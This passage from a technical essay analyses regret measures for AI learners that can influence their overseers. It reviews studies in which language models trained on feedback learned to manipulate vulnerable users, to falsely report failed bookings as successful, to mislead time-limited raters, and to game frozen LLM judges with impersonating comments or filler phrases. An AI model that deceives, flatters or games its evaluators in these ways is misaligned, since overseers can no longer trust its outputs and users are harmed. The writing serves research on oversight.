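$$\mathrm{PR}(T)=\max_{\pi^*}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V^{\pi^*}\big(R_\infty(\pi^*)\big)-V^{\pi^t}(g^t)\Big]$$

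This definition evaluates each alternative as though the adversary's response to it had already settled by the first episode, so it leaves out the period in which the adversary is still adjusting. Applied to the running example with S as the starting point, it would score constant flattery as though the overseer had always been lax. The benchmark would then leave out flattery's only drawback, its poor score from the original overseer. It would fall from 0.6 to 0, and each learner's regret would equal its cumulative loss.

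The running example does not strictly fit this framework, which assumes that the adversary responds only to the learner's recent policies. In the example, no amount of flattery produces the lax standard after one antagonising output, however long ago that output was. Arora also assumes that a small change in the learner's policy causes only a small change in the response.

### Dynamic-reward MDPs

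Policy regret takes for granted that each loss should come from the standard in force at the time. Carroll and colleagues treat this as one choice among several. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of sequential decisions, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a single reward function. Their extension, the dynamic-reward MDP, has five parts:

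$$M=\langle \mathcal{S},\Theta,\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T},R_\theta\rangle$$

The new part is Θ, the set of reward functions a person might have, each labelled by a value of θ. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the joint probabilities of the next state and the next θ. The same event may have different rewards under different values of θ.

A policy can then be optimal according to one version of the person and poor according to another. Carroll and colleagues call a dynamic-reward MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. The running example is ambiguous because the initial overseer prefers honesty throughout, the lax one prefers flattery and the informed one prefers explanation.

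Someone therefore has to decide which reward function applies to which round. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that settle this in different ways. Two of them let the learner gain from changing the person. The real-time objective scores each action by the reward function the person has when it occurs:

$$U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The final-reward objective scores the whole history by the reward function the person has at the end:

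$$U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_{\theta_{T+1}}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

If rewards are losses with the sign reversed, maximising the real-time objective is the same as minimising the cumulative loss, so this objective ranks learners in the same order as policy regret. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They liken the final-reward objective to the usual way of training language models on human preferences, in which annotators compare responses after reading them. Both comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions about how the training works.

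The final-reward objective rewards influencing the overseer even more than the real-time objective does. In the running example, suppose we rescore all 100 outputs by the standard reached after round 100. Constant flattery then has a total loss of 0, compared with 10 for explanation, 20 for honesty and 100 for antagonism. Flattery also has the lowest loss if there is only one round, because the lax overseer it produces gives it a loss of 0. The real-time objective would instead count the initial overseer's loss of 0.6.

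### Bob and the conspiracy content

The main example in Carroll and colleagues concerns Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing the content puts Bob in an "influenced" state, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. The rewards are:

| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

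The rewards for doing nothing come from a mathematically identical version of the story, in which an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman named Diana to exercise. Once she has more energy, she welcomes the nudges.

If Bob starts in his natural state, a system that always shows him the content receives −100 in the first round and 100 in each later one, for a total of 100T − 200 over T rounds. A system that never shows it receives 10T. With two rounds, the totals are 0 and 20, so never showing it is better. With three, they are 100 and 30, and the best policy under the real-time objective is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Under the final-reward objective, that policy is best even with a single round, because the influenced Bob gives it 100, while the natural Bob gives only 10 for not showing the content.

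A defender of the real-time objective might accept this result and argue that if Bob really gains 100 in every later round, perhaps the system ought to influence him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument depends on two disputed assumptions: that a person's welfare is the sum of separate amounts at different times, and that rewards reported by the natural Bob and the influenced Bob are on the same scale.

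Another possible defence is that −100 is the wrong number. If the natural Bob knows the system will run for a long time, the strength of his objection should grow with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. The influenced Bob could raise his own figures in response, the natural Bob could then raise his again, and the process would never settle.

Another obstacle in the running example is that losses cannot exceed 1. Even if the initial overseer gave flattery the worst possible score, constant flattery would lose only 1 in total, while honesty loses 0.2 per round, so flattery would have the lower total loss once there were more than five rounds. An overseer with a bounded scale can penalize behavior it objects to only in the rounds before its standard changes, and over a long horizon those rounds add very little to the total loss.

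### Long horizons and the incentive to influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for what they call 2-reward problems. These meet the following conditions:

- The person has one of two reward functions and starts with $\theta_{\text{old}}$.
- The transitions involve no chance.
- The switch to $\theta_{\text{new}}$ requires a particular influencing action in a state that the system can reach.
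- After the switch, the person never returns to $\theta_{\text{old}}$.

Let $\bar r$ be the average real-time reward per round over an unlimited horizon, and let $s'$ be the state immediately after the influencing action. The theorem applies to finite problems of this kind in which some policy π satisfies

$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta_{\text{new}})-\max_{\pi_0}\bar r(\pi_0,s_1,\theta_{\text{old}})>\varepsilon$$

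Here $\pi_0$ ranges over the policies that never cause the switch, and ε is a positive margin. When the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward then makes the person's reward function develop differently from how it would if the system did nothing.

The running example meets these conditions if we keep only honesty and flattery. The average loss is 0 after the change and 0.2 without it, so the gap is 0.2 per round. Flattery incurs a one-time upfront loss of 0.4, which any positive gap eventually offsets. The conditions also hold if we keep only honesty and explanation, with a gap of 0.1. The theorem therefore predicts an incentive to teach the overseer as well as to flatter them.

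The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Influencing him is still optimal after three rounds, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Changing the planning horizon removes some incentives to influence people and may create others. The theorem seems to support short horizons, because a system that plans only a few steps ahead cannot learn a form of influence that takes longer, and may not have time to make up the reward it loses by using a quick one. But Carroll and colleagues also describe influence that increases reward only in the short run. Clickbait gets a higher immediate reward than ordinary news, then leaves users disillusioned with later recommendations. A recommender that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it until near the end. They note that avoiding clickbait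 was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Language models trained on user feedback

The arithmetic above assumes that the learner finds the profitable form of influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models do so in practice. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on simulated ratings equivalent to a thumbs up or thumbs down. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from individual responses marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of responses to compare. Other language models played the users. The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts in four settings:

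| Setting | What the model learned to do | Why its ratings rose |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or use violence | These users already rewarded approval |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with users, however extreme their views | These users already rewarded agreement |
| Booking assistance | Say that a failed booking had succeeded, or discourage the trip | Users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed |
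| Action advice | Leave out the harms of something the user was thinking of trying | Users who tried it had a good experience and rated later replies more highly |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, showed the same pattern.

In the therapy and political settings, the overseer's standard did not change, because Williams and colleagues updated the chatbot but not the simulated users, and each conversation had only one exchange. The model exploited a fixed weakness in how certain users give ratings. If we treat each conversation as a round, the losses are oblivious and policy regret equals external regret. A model that had learned to encourage a drug user would have low regret by both measures, because that response earned the best rating available.

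The booking setting also relies mainly on a fixed weakness. Users judged the answer by their usual criterion, whether they had a booking, but they applied it to false information. Discouraging users from travelling is less clear, since a user who no longer wants to travel has a different goal.

Action advice comes closest to a change of standard. The chatbot's advice affected what the user did, and the user's experience then affected the ratings of later replies in the same conversation. The same reply could therefore be rated differently depending on what the chatbot had said earlier. The change lasted only for that conversation. Williams and colleagues also call the setup unrealistic, because a user who chose the harmful action always had a good experience.

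They also varied the share of users whom the chatbot could manipulate. In the therapy setting, some users had descriptions suggesting they were gullible or overdependent, while others appeared independent and rewarded sound advice. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model still learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, and it behaved appropriately with everyone else. This strategy maximises ratings. If the comparator class includes strategies that treat users differently, the benchmark for regret is a system that manipulates exactly the users on whom manipulation works.

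Averages over all users can hide such behaviour. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training improved scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when three quarters of the training data was safety data.

Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which in effect gave a different overseer a veto. This often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filtering model was less likely to catch.

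The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of long horizons. In exploratory runs with up to 10 steps, Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to produce more effective manipulation. The theorem about long horizons describes optimal policies, so this result neither supports nor contradicts it.

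It is also unclear whether the trained models planned to manipulate anyone. When Williams and colleagues let a model reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as being good for the user and was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This reasoning would look like a plan if it reflected how the model chose its answer. But written reasoning can differ from the process that produces the answer, and they draw no firm conclusion from it.

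All the users in these experiments were simulated. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others, which found that training on human feedback can lead language models to mislead the people who rate their answers to factual and coding questions. That weakness is also fixed, since the raters still wanted correct answers but failed to recognise wrong ones. Paid raters are harder to exploit than users in one respect, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular rater who will judge its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

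## Scoring against a frozen overseer

Flattery has the lowest loss in the running example because a flattered overseer scores 99 of the 100 rounds. A designer can remove that advantage by choosing one standard in advance and scoring every output by it, no matter how the real overseer changes.

### Regret under one fixed standard

Write θ* for the chosen standard. Frozen-overseer regret is the learner's loss under θ* minus the loss of the best alternative under θ*:

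$$R^{\theta^*}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{\theta^*}(a_t)-\min_{a\in A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{\theta^*}(a)$$

The formula leaves out $\theta_t$, the overseer's actual standard in round $t$, so earlier outputs can't affect the loss of a later one. This makes the losses oblivious in the sense of Arora and colleagues. External regret and policy regret are equal for such losses, and the ordinary guarantees apply to both.

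This holds only if the learner's outputs don't affect its later inputs either. Suppose the learner receives a question $x_t$ in each round, so that the loss is $\ell_{\theta^*}(x_t,a_t)$. If a discouraging answer leads the user to ask easier questions afterwards, the losses are adaptive again, even though the standard is fixed. The condition holds for the learner in the running example and for a system that works through a fixed list of unrelated questions, but usually not for a chatbot in a long conversation.

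With the live overseer's scores, exponential weights ended up flattering in about a third of runs. Suppose that after each round it instead sees how all four outputs score under the initial standard S, with the learning rate still at 0.12. Its expected regret over 100 rounds is then about 11, below the guaranteed maximum of about 24, and by the last round it gives the honest answer with a probability of about 91%. Its first output still changes the real overseer's standard in three quarters of runs, but the change no longer affects the algorithm's score.

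### How developers freeze an overseer

Nobody can freeze a person, so developers freeze a model of the person's judgments. The usual method is to train a reward model once and leave it unchanged while the learner trains. Carroll and colleagues suggest that, on one interpretation, this amounts to optimising what they call the initial reward:

$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_{\theta_1}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

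One objective scores the entire future with the person's initial reward function, $\theta_1$. If the designer replaces $\theta_1$ with another standard that seems more correct, the objective is called privileged reward. Both objectives rank learners by their loss under a frozen overseer.

A language model can also act as the judge, as long as developers fix its version, prompt and settings. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) gave each judge a mathematics problem and a proposed solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No", and Wang fixed the conversion of this preference to a 0-to-1 scale before training. A judge isn't frozen if it keeps its earlier verdicts in its context, even when its weights are fixed, or if its provider replaces the model without changing its name.

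Fixing a rubric freezes less of the standard than fixing a judge does, because whoever applies the criteria can still reinterpret them, as Shankar and colleagues observed. To freeze the standard, developers have to fix both the rubric and the model that applies it. This also preserves the standard's gaps. For example, a rambling answer would still get full marks under the limewater rubric.

### The running example under the initial standard

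If the designer freezes the overseer at S, the constant learners have these results over 100 rounds:

| Output in every round | Loss under S | Frozen regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (honest) | 20 | 0 | 19.4 |
| E (explaining) | 40 | 20 | 9.7 |
| F (flattering) | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| D (antagonising) | 90 | 70 | 99.3 |

Flattery no longer helps, and the honest learner has no regret. But the learner that corrects the overseer's mistake has a regret of 20. The frozen overseer never learns from the correction, so it gives the explanation a loss of 0.4 in round 100, as it did in round 1. The real overseer, having learned from it, would give the explanation a loss of 0.1.

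Frozen regret scores the learner's outputs but not their effect on the overseer, so it also doesn't measure how long that effect lasts. A learner that flatters once and then gives 99 honest answers has a regret of only 0.4, although its first answer makes the real overseer permanently lax. The learner that explains in every round has a regret 50 times as large, even though it leaves the overseer better informed.

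### Lock-in

The penalty for explaining is a mild case of what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, in which a system keeps a person unnaturally attached to one reward function. In their example, developers train a therapy chatbot on a model of one user's current preferences. If the user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if the user would inevitably have questioned them later. A frozen standard leaves out such changes of mind whether or not the learner contributed to them.

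The problem is worse if the standard was already distorted when it was frozen. Suppose developers learn Bob's reward function after he has become a conspiracy theorist. The best policy under that function always shows him conspiracy content. If Bob later lost interest, the policy would draw him back in, because his new preferences don't count. In the running example, a designer who freezes the overseer after it has become lax gives flattery a regret of 0, honesty 50 and explanation 60.

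A system can also gain by preventing a harmless change. Carroll and colleagues adapt a cooperative cooking game in which a human and a robot share a kitchen. The human initially cares about the team's score and about delivering finished dishes, but comes to enjoy handling onions after handling some. The human could drop an onion into a pot while walking past, which would raise the score but also make the human want to spend more time on onions and less on deliveries. A robot that optimises the human's initial reward therefore has an incentive to block the human's way to the pot.

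### When serving the old standard changes the person

One argument for a frozen standard is that a system has no incentive to change the person if its score doesn't take those changes into account. Carroll and colleagues reject this argument with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it does, he becomes a poet and hates it.

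The policy that scores highest under Derek's initial reward function turns him into a poet and keeps encouraging him to remain one. The later Derek rates every round of this at −10, but the objective doesn't include his later ratings, so the same policy would be optimal even if he rated each round at −1,000. The assistant isn't rewarded for changing Derek's preferences. The change is a side effect of the life that scores best under his old ones.

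In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target, and an AI system can raise the target by making him anxious about dehydration. Charlie initially rates his situation at −1 and drinking two units at 0, so the best policy by his initial standard raises the target to three. He then drinks two units, but he is anxious and one unit short of his new target, and he now rates his situation at −5.

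Freezing the overseer can also remove useful negative feedback. Real users become disillusioned with clickbait, but a frozen copy of a new user never does, so clickbait gets the highest score in every round.

The running example avoids this failure only because the output with the lowest loss under S is also the one that does not change the overseer. If honest answers made the overseer hostile from round 2 onwards, constant honesty would still have a frozen regret of 0, but the real overseer would give it a total loss of 0.2 + 99 = 99.2.

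### Fooling a judge that never changes

A frozen judge also imperfectly approximates the standard its designer meant to freeze. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Once developers freeze such a judge, its mistakes become part of θ*. A wrong answer that the judge scores well then has low loss and low frozen regret, and only an independent check of correctness can expose the error.

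Wen, Zhong and colleagues made that check with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well under a model of human ratings. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two fixed reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, which imitated how people check code.

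Time-limited evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
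| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The answers were barely more correct than before. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write programs that failed in ways the evaluators' tests missed.

In the study by Wen and colleagues, RLHF made outputs harder to judge in the time allowed. They describe this as weakening people's ability to evaluate, but RLHF changed the outputs, not the evaluators, who didn't know which model had produced an output and never saw the same question twice. Freezing the overseer would not make those outputs easier to judge.

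The models were small, and the time limits probably made the evaluators easier to fool, but later work has found similar failures with automated judges. In general, as optimisation against a reward model continues, the score keeps rising while real quality stalls and then declines. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises this pattern, and Gao and others established scaling laws for it in 2023.

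Some of the exploits are crude. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a training run that collapsed because a 72-billion-parameter judge rewarded empty openings such as "Thought process:", even though it had the reference answer. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and the learner produced apologies until training broke down. An exploit can also arise without any change to the learner's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an optimiser that only rewrote prompts and ended up padding every answer with keywords that the judge scored highly.

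Wang measured how far a frozen judge's acceptance of answers can diverge from their accuracy by training two small models on school mathematics problems against judges that could not see the correct answers. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The share of answers the judge accepted rose in all 11 pairings where it was recorded. In the most extreme pairing, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. If an accepted answer has a loss of 0 and a rejected one a loss of 1, no alternative could have had a lower loss than this model, although nearly all its answers were wrong.

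When Wang trained the larger model on correct labels instead, its accuracy rose by 0.054, so the judge's reward was the reason it had failed to improve. The smaller model didn't detectably improve with correct labels, but it didn't collapse. Stronger judges reduced the problem without removing it. Late in training, the largest judge in the main comparison, with 7 billion parameters, accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the others accepted between 76% and 99%. One solution it accepted was fluent and correct until the last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

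Accuracy on a fixed test can still be a poor guide to which judge to freeze. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which of a judge's weaknesses a learner exploits first. The best predictor was exposure, which combines how often the untrained learner produces a pattern with how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Exposure separated exploited patterns from the rest with a score of 0.974, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the judge's accuracy scored 0.379. In one comparison, learners exploited the more accurate of two judges in all three runs and the other in only one. These results don't contradict Wang, who measured each judge on the starting models' own answers and found that the learners produced fluent wrong solutions, with no sign of tricks based on empty phrases.

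*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) reports the same failure with much larger models. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The learner had begun to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses contained these comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500, although its weights did not change.

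They reduced the problem by adding a critic, which argues that the learner's answer is wrong and earns the share of the judge's votes that the answer doesn't win. Accuracy then peaked at about 75% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 77% for training on the correct answers. The judge was still frozen, but the critic was the same model as the learner and trained alongside it. The same answer could therefore receive a different loss later in training, so the losses were no longer oblivious. In preliminary experiments, frozen critics did no better than no critic, which suggests that the benefit came from the part of the overseer that adapted. The length of the critiques also had to be capped, because the judge favoured long arguments and the critic otherwise won almost every time by writing more.

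### Periodic refreezing

The obvious remedy when a learner exploits its overseer is to update the overseer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a reward model that continually adapts to the learner's internal activity, so that the learner can't keep exploiting a fixed pattern. A more cautious designer might freeze the overseer for a while, update it with new ratings, and freeze it again.

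Each update gives the learner's earlier outputs another chance to affect its later scores. Suppose the designer scores the first k rounds of the running example under S and the rest under the standard that the real overseer has reached by then. Constant honesty loses 20 over 100 rounds, constant explanation loses 10 + 0.3k, and constant flattery loses 0.6k:

| Update after round | H | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
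| 10 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| 33 | 20 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 50 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

If the overseer is updated within the first 33 rounds, the learner gains by teaching it and gains more by flattering it. Later updates seem safe only if the learner has to repeat one output. A learner that is honest for 49 rounds, flatters in round 50 just before the update, and keeps flattering afterwards loses 10.4, about half as much as the honest learner.

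Updating the judge often gives the learner less time to exploit it but more opportunities to influence the overseer. In Wang's experiments, after between 13 and 49 training steps, the judges were accepting on average 30% of the wrong answers they would originally have rejected, so developers would have to update often to stay ahead of such a learner. New ratings may correct the old judge's mistakes, but they may also reflect changes that the learner caused in the raters, and the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. Updates also don't necessarily end lock-in. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he may ask for more of the same when developers consult him again.

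### Which standard to freeze

The initial standard has no special authority. It is the one the overseer happened to have when the designer collected the ratings, and in the running example it includes a mistake. The frozen regret of each constant learner depends heavily on the choice:

| Output in every round | Frozen at S | Frozen at L | Frozen at I | Frozen at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (honest) | 0 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
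| E (explaining) | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| F (flattering) | 40 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| D (antagonising) | 70 | 90 | 80 | 0 |

No behaviour has zero regret in every column, because the example is normatively ambiguous. The designer therefore has to decide which version of the overseer to trust.

Carroll and colleagues argue that no general objective can make this decision from the numbers alone, using the mathematically identical cases of Bob and of Diana, the woman with the AI trainer. Suppose that the right policy respects Bob as he was before the influence and Diana as she is after it, and that a single problem starts at random in either case. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a general objective leads to the same behaviour in both, which must be wrong in at least one.

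Similarly, suppose F in the running example stood for an unwelcome truth instead of flattery. The overseer would initially give it a loss of 0.6 and, once convinced, a loss of 0. This reading requires no change to the losses for F or H, but many people would then want to score the learner by the overseer's later standard.

One could object that these descriptions are incomplete, and that if it matters whether a change came about through deception or through good reasons, the model should include that information. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on missing information. They reply that developers can't realistically elicit everything relevant from people, and that the rewards developers learn for two such cases could easily be the same. This makes the argument narrower but still relevant in practice.

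Another response is to freeze an idealised standard. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Developers could try to infer such a standard by correcting ordinary feedback for human biases. That requires an accurate model of the biases, and earlier research has found that developers generally can't learn one from people's behaviour. They could instead ask a fully informed and impartial person, but no such person exists. Even the right standard, once frozen, could lead to Derek's situation, in which satisfying the standard means moving the person away from it.

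In the running example, a designer who knows that the overseer is mistaken could freeze the informed standard, I. Explanation would then have a regret of 0 and flattery a regret of 80. But the designer would have to predict how the overseer would judge once informed, and already know that the change from S to I is learning while the change from S to L is corruption.

### Scoring by several standards at once

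Instead of choosing one standard, a designer could require a policy to do acceptably under all of them. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. In terms of losses, with H as the inaction policy because it leaves the overseer's standard alone, the condition is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_\theta(a_t)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_\theta(H)\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\{S,L,I,B\}$$

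Always outputting H is the only behaviour that passes, because any other output increases the loss under S. Constant explanation, for example, loses 40 under S, compared with 20 for honesty, and 60 under L, compared with 50. The lax overseer would also veto a correction, even though that overseer exists only if the learner flatters.

If several policies pass, Carroll and colleagues choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better under one standard without being worse under another. The test checks only whether each version of a person prefers the policy to inaction, so the versions don't have to use the rating scale in the same way.

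Worst-case regret does need a common scale. It takes a behaviour's frozen regret under each standard and keeps the largest:

$$W(a_1,\ldots,a_T)=\max_{\theta\in\{S,L,I\}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_\theta(a_t)-\min_{a\in A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_\theta(a)\Big]$$

Over 100 rounds, this is 50 for honesty, 60 for explanation, 80 for flattery and 90 for antagonism. Including the hostile standard would not change these figures, since every output has zero regret under it.

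Honesty ranks first, but the ranking depends on which standards the designer includes. With only S and L, flattery has the lowest worst-case regret, at 40, compared with 50 for honesty. With only S and I, honesty and explanation tie at 20.

The result also depends on the restriction to constant behaviours. Among all sequences of 100 outputs, the lowest worst-case regret comes from 43 flattering answers and 57 explanations, in any order, with no plain honest answers. This mixture has a regret of 28.6 under S, 34.2 under L and 34.4 under I. It hedges between the lax and informed standards, although the real overseer would adopt at most one of them, and neither if the learner had stayed honest.

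The common objection that such cautious rules favour inaction applies fully to unambiguous desirability, but applies to worst-case regret only when the learner must repeat one output. Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings, including Bob's and Diana's, inaction may be the only policy that satisfies unambiguous desirability. They reply that if every action a system could take would be unacceptable to some version of the person, developers should perhaps reconsider building it. Each of the other objectives they compare can select a policy that some version of the person considers worse than having no system.

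This reply is convincing for a recommender that might radicalise Bob, but weaker for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which is meant to change people, sometimes in ways they initially resist. In the running example, the rule leaves the overseer's mistake uncorrected for 100 rounds, which the informed overseer would count as a regret of 20.

The rule's results also depend on what the designer treats as inaction. If the default were D, all four constant behaviours would pass, including flattery. If it were F, only flattery would pass, because the lax overseer gives it a perfect score. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that an inaction policy can be hard to define in practice and recommend extra caution in those cases.

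Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the drinking-water example, the policy that makes Charlie anxious is unambiguously desirable, because every version of him prefers it to inaction. Yet he ends up rating his situation at −5, whereas he would have rated it at −1 without the system.

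## Scoring against an overseer the learner did not influence

A frozen standard leaves out every later change in the overseer, including changes that would have happened without the learner. A designer can instead let the standard change only as it would have if a harmless policy had acted in the learner's place.

### Regret under the standards that would have arisen

Choose a safe policy, meaning a reference policy that the designer expects to influence the overseer as little as possible. Write $\tilde a_t$ for the output it would give in round t, and $\tilde\theta_t$ for the standard the overseer would then have had. This counterfactual path starts from the real initial standard, so $\tilde\theta_1=\theta_1$, and continues with

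$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=g_t(\tilde\theta_t,\tilde a_t)$$

The subscript on g allows the overseer to change for reasons unrelated to any output. Counterfactual-overseer regret is

$$C_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{\tilde\theta_t}(a_t)-\min_{a\in A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{\tilde\theta_t}(a)$$

The learner's real outputs are scored by the standards the overseer would have formed from the safe policy's outputs. Because the learner's own outputs don't affect these standards, the losses can vary from round to round and still be oblivious, and exponential weights keeps its guarantee if someone can supply the counterfactual losses.

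In the original running example, with H as the safe policy, this regret equals frozen regret at S because honest answers do not change the standard. To make the two differ, suppose that an overseer left with H would study the subject independently and hold the informed standard, I, from round 41. The other transitions are unchanged.

Constant explanation now has a counterfactual loss of 40 × 0.4 + 60 × 0.1 = 22, and constant honesty has 40 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.3 = 26. The table compares the three measures over 100 rounds of this variant.

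| Output in every round | Counterfactual loss | Counterfactual regret | Frozen regret at S | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (explaining) | 22 | 0 | 20 | 9.7 |
| H (honest) | 26 | 4 | 0 | 25.4 |
| F (flattering) | 78 | 56 | 40 | 0 |
| D (antagonising) | 90 | 68 | 70 | 99.3 |

The counterfactual measure credits explanation because the overseer would have come to value it anyway. It gives flattery no credit for the lax standard, because the overseer adopts that standard only if the learner flatters. The comparison between explanation and honesty depends on when the overseer would have changed independently. If the overseer would have kept standard S for k rounds, explanation has a loss of 10 + 0.3k and honesty has a loss of 30 − 0.1k, so explanation has the lower loss only when k is below 50.

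The measure also shares a weakness with frozen regret. A learner that flatters once and then gives 99 honest answers has a regret of 4.4, only 0.4 more than the always-honest learner, even though its one flattering answer prevented the real overseer from ever learning.

### Two copies of the world

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same idea to define what an agent should maximise. Their causal diagram contains two copies of most variables. In the actual copy, the agent's actions produce the states $S_t$. In the hypothetical copy, a fixed policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ chooses the actions, and users update the reward function in response, which produces $\tilde\Theta_t$. The two copies meet only in the reward:

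$$\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$$

The agent's actions affect the actual states but not the reward function that scores them. In one example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and a user corrects it if the agent passes by. Suppose the policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the reward function would favour diamonds if it followed $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, so it collects diamonds.

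Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent can have only one reason to influence the actual reward function: to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. Their result assumes that the reward function affects the environment only through the agent's actions, carries no information about how the environment works, and scores states rather than later reward functions. The incentive to seek information is often useful, but it could also lead an agent to interrogate its user forcefully.

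Human overseers often violate the first assumption. A user whose standards have fallen may also ask easier questions, and the counterfactual overseer would then score the learner's answers to those. The learner can still gain by lowering the real user's standards, even though the counterfactual overseer doesn't use the lowered standards.

Carroll and colleagues define two related objectives by comparison with inaction. The natural-shifts objective scores each action by the reward functions the person might have had at that point if the system had done nothing:

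$$U_{\text{natural}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy. If the overseer in the variant had only a 50% chance of learning by round 41, standards S and I would each receive half the weight from then on. Honesty and explanation would tie in those rounds, with an expected loss of 0.25 each.

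The constrained objective goes back to the person's real reward functions, but it allows only policies that leave their evolution exactly as inaction would:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_T\mid\pi)=P(\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_T\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

In the variant where the overseer is certain to learn, the best policy under both objectives is to give honest answers for 40 rounds and explanations for the next 60, for a total loss of 14. The learner should therefore wait to explain the point until the overseer already understands it.

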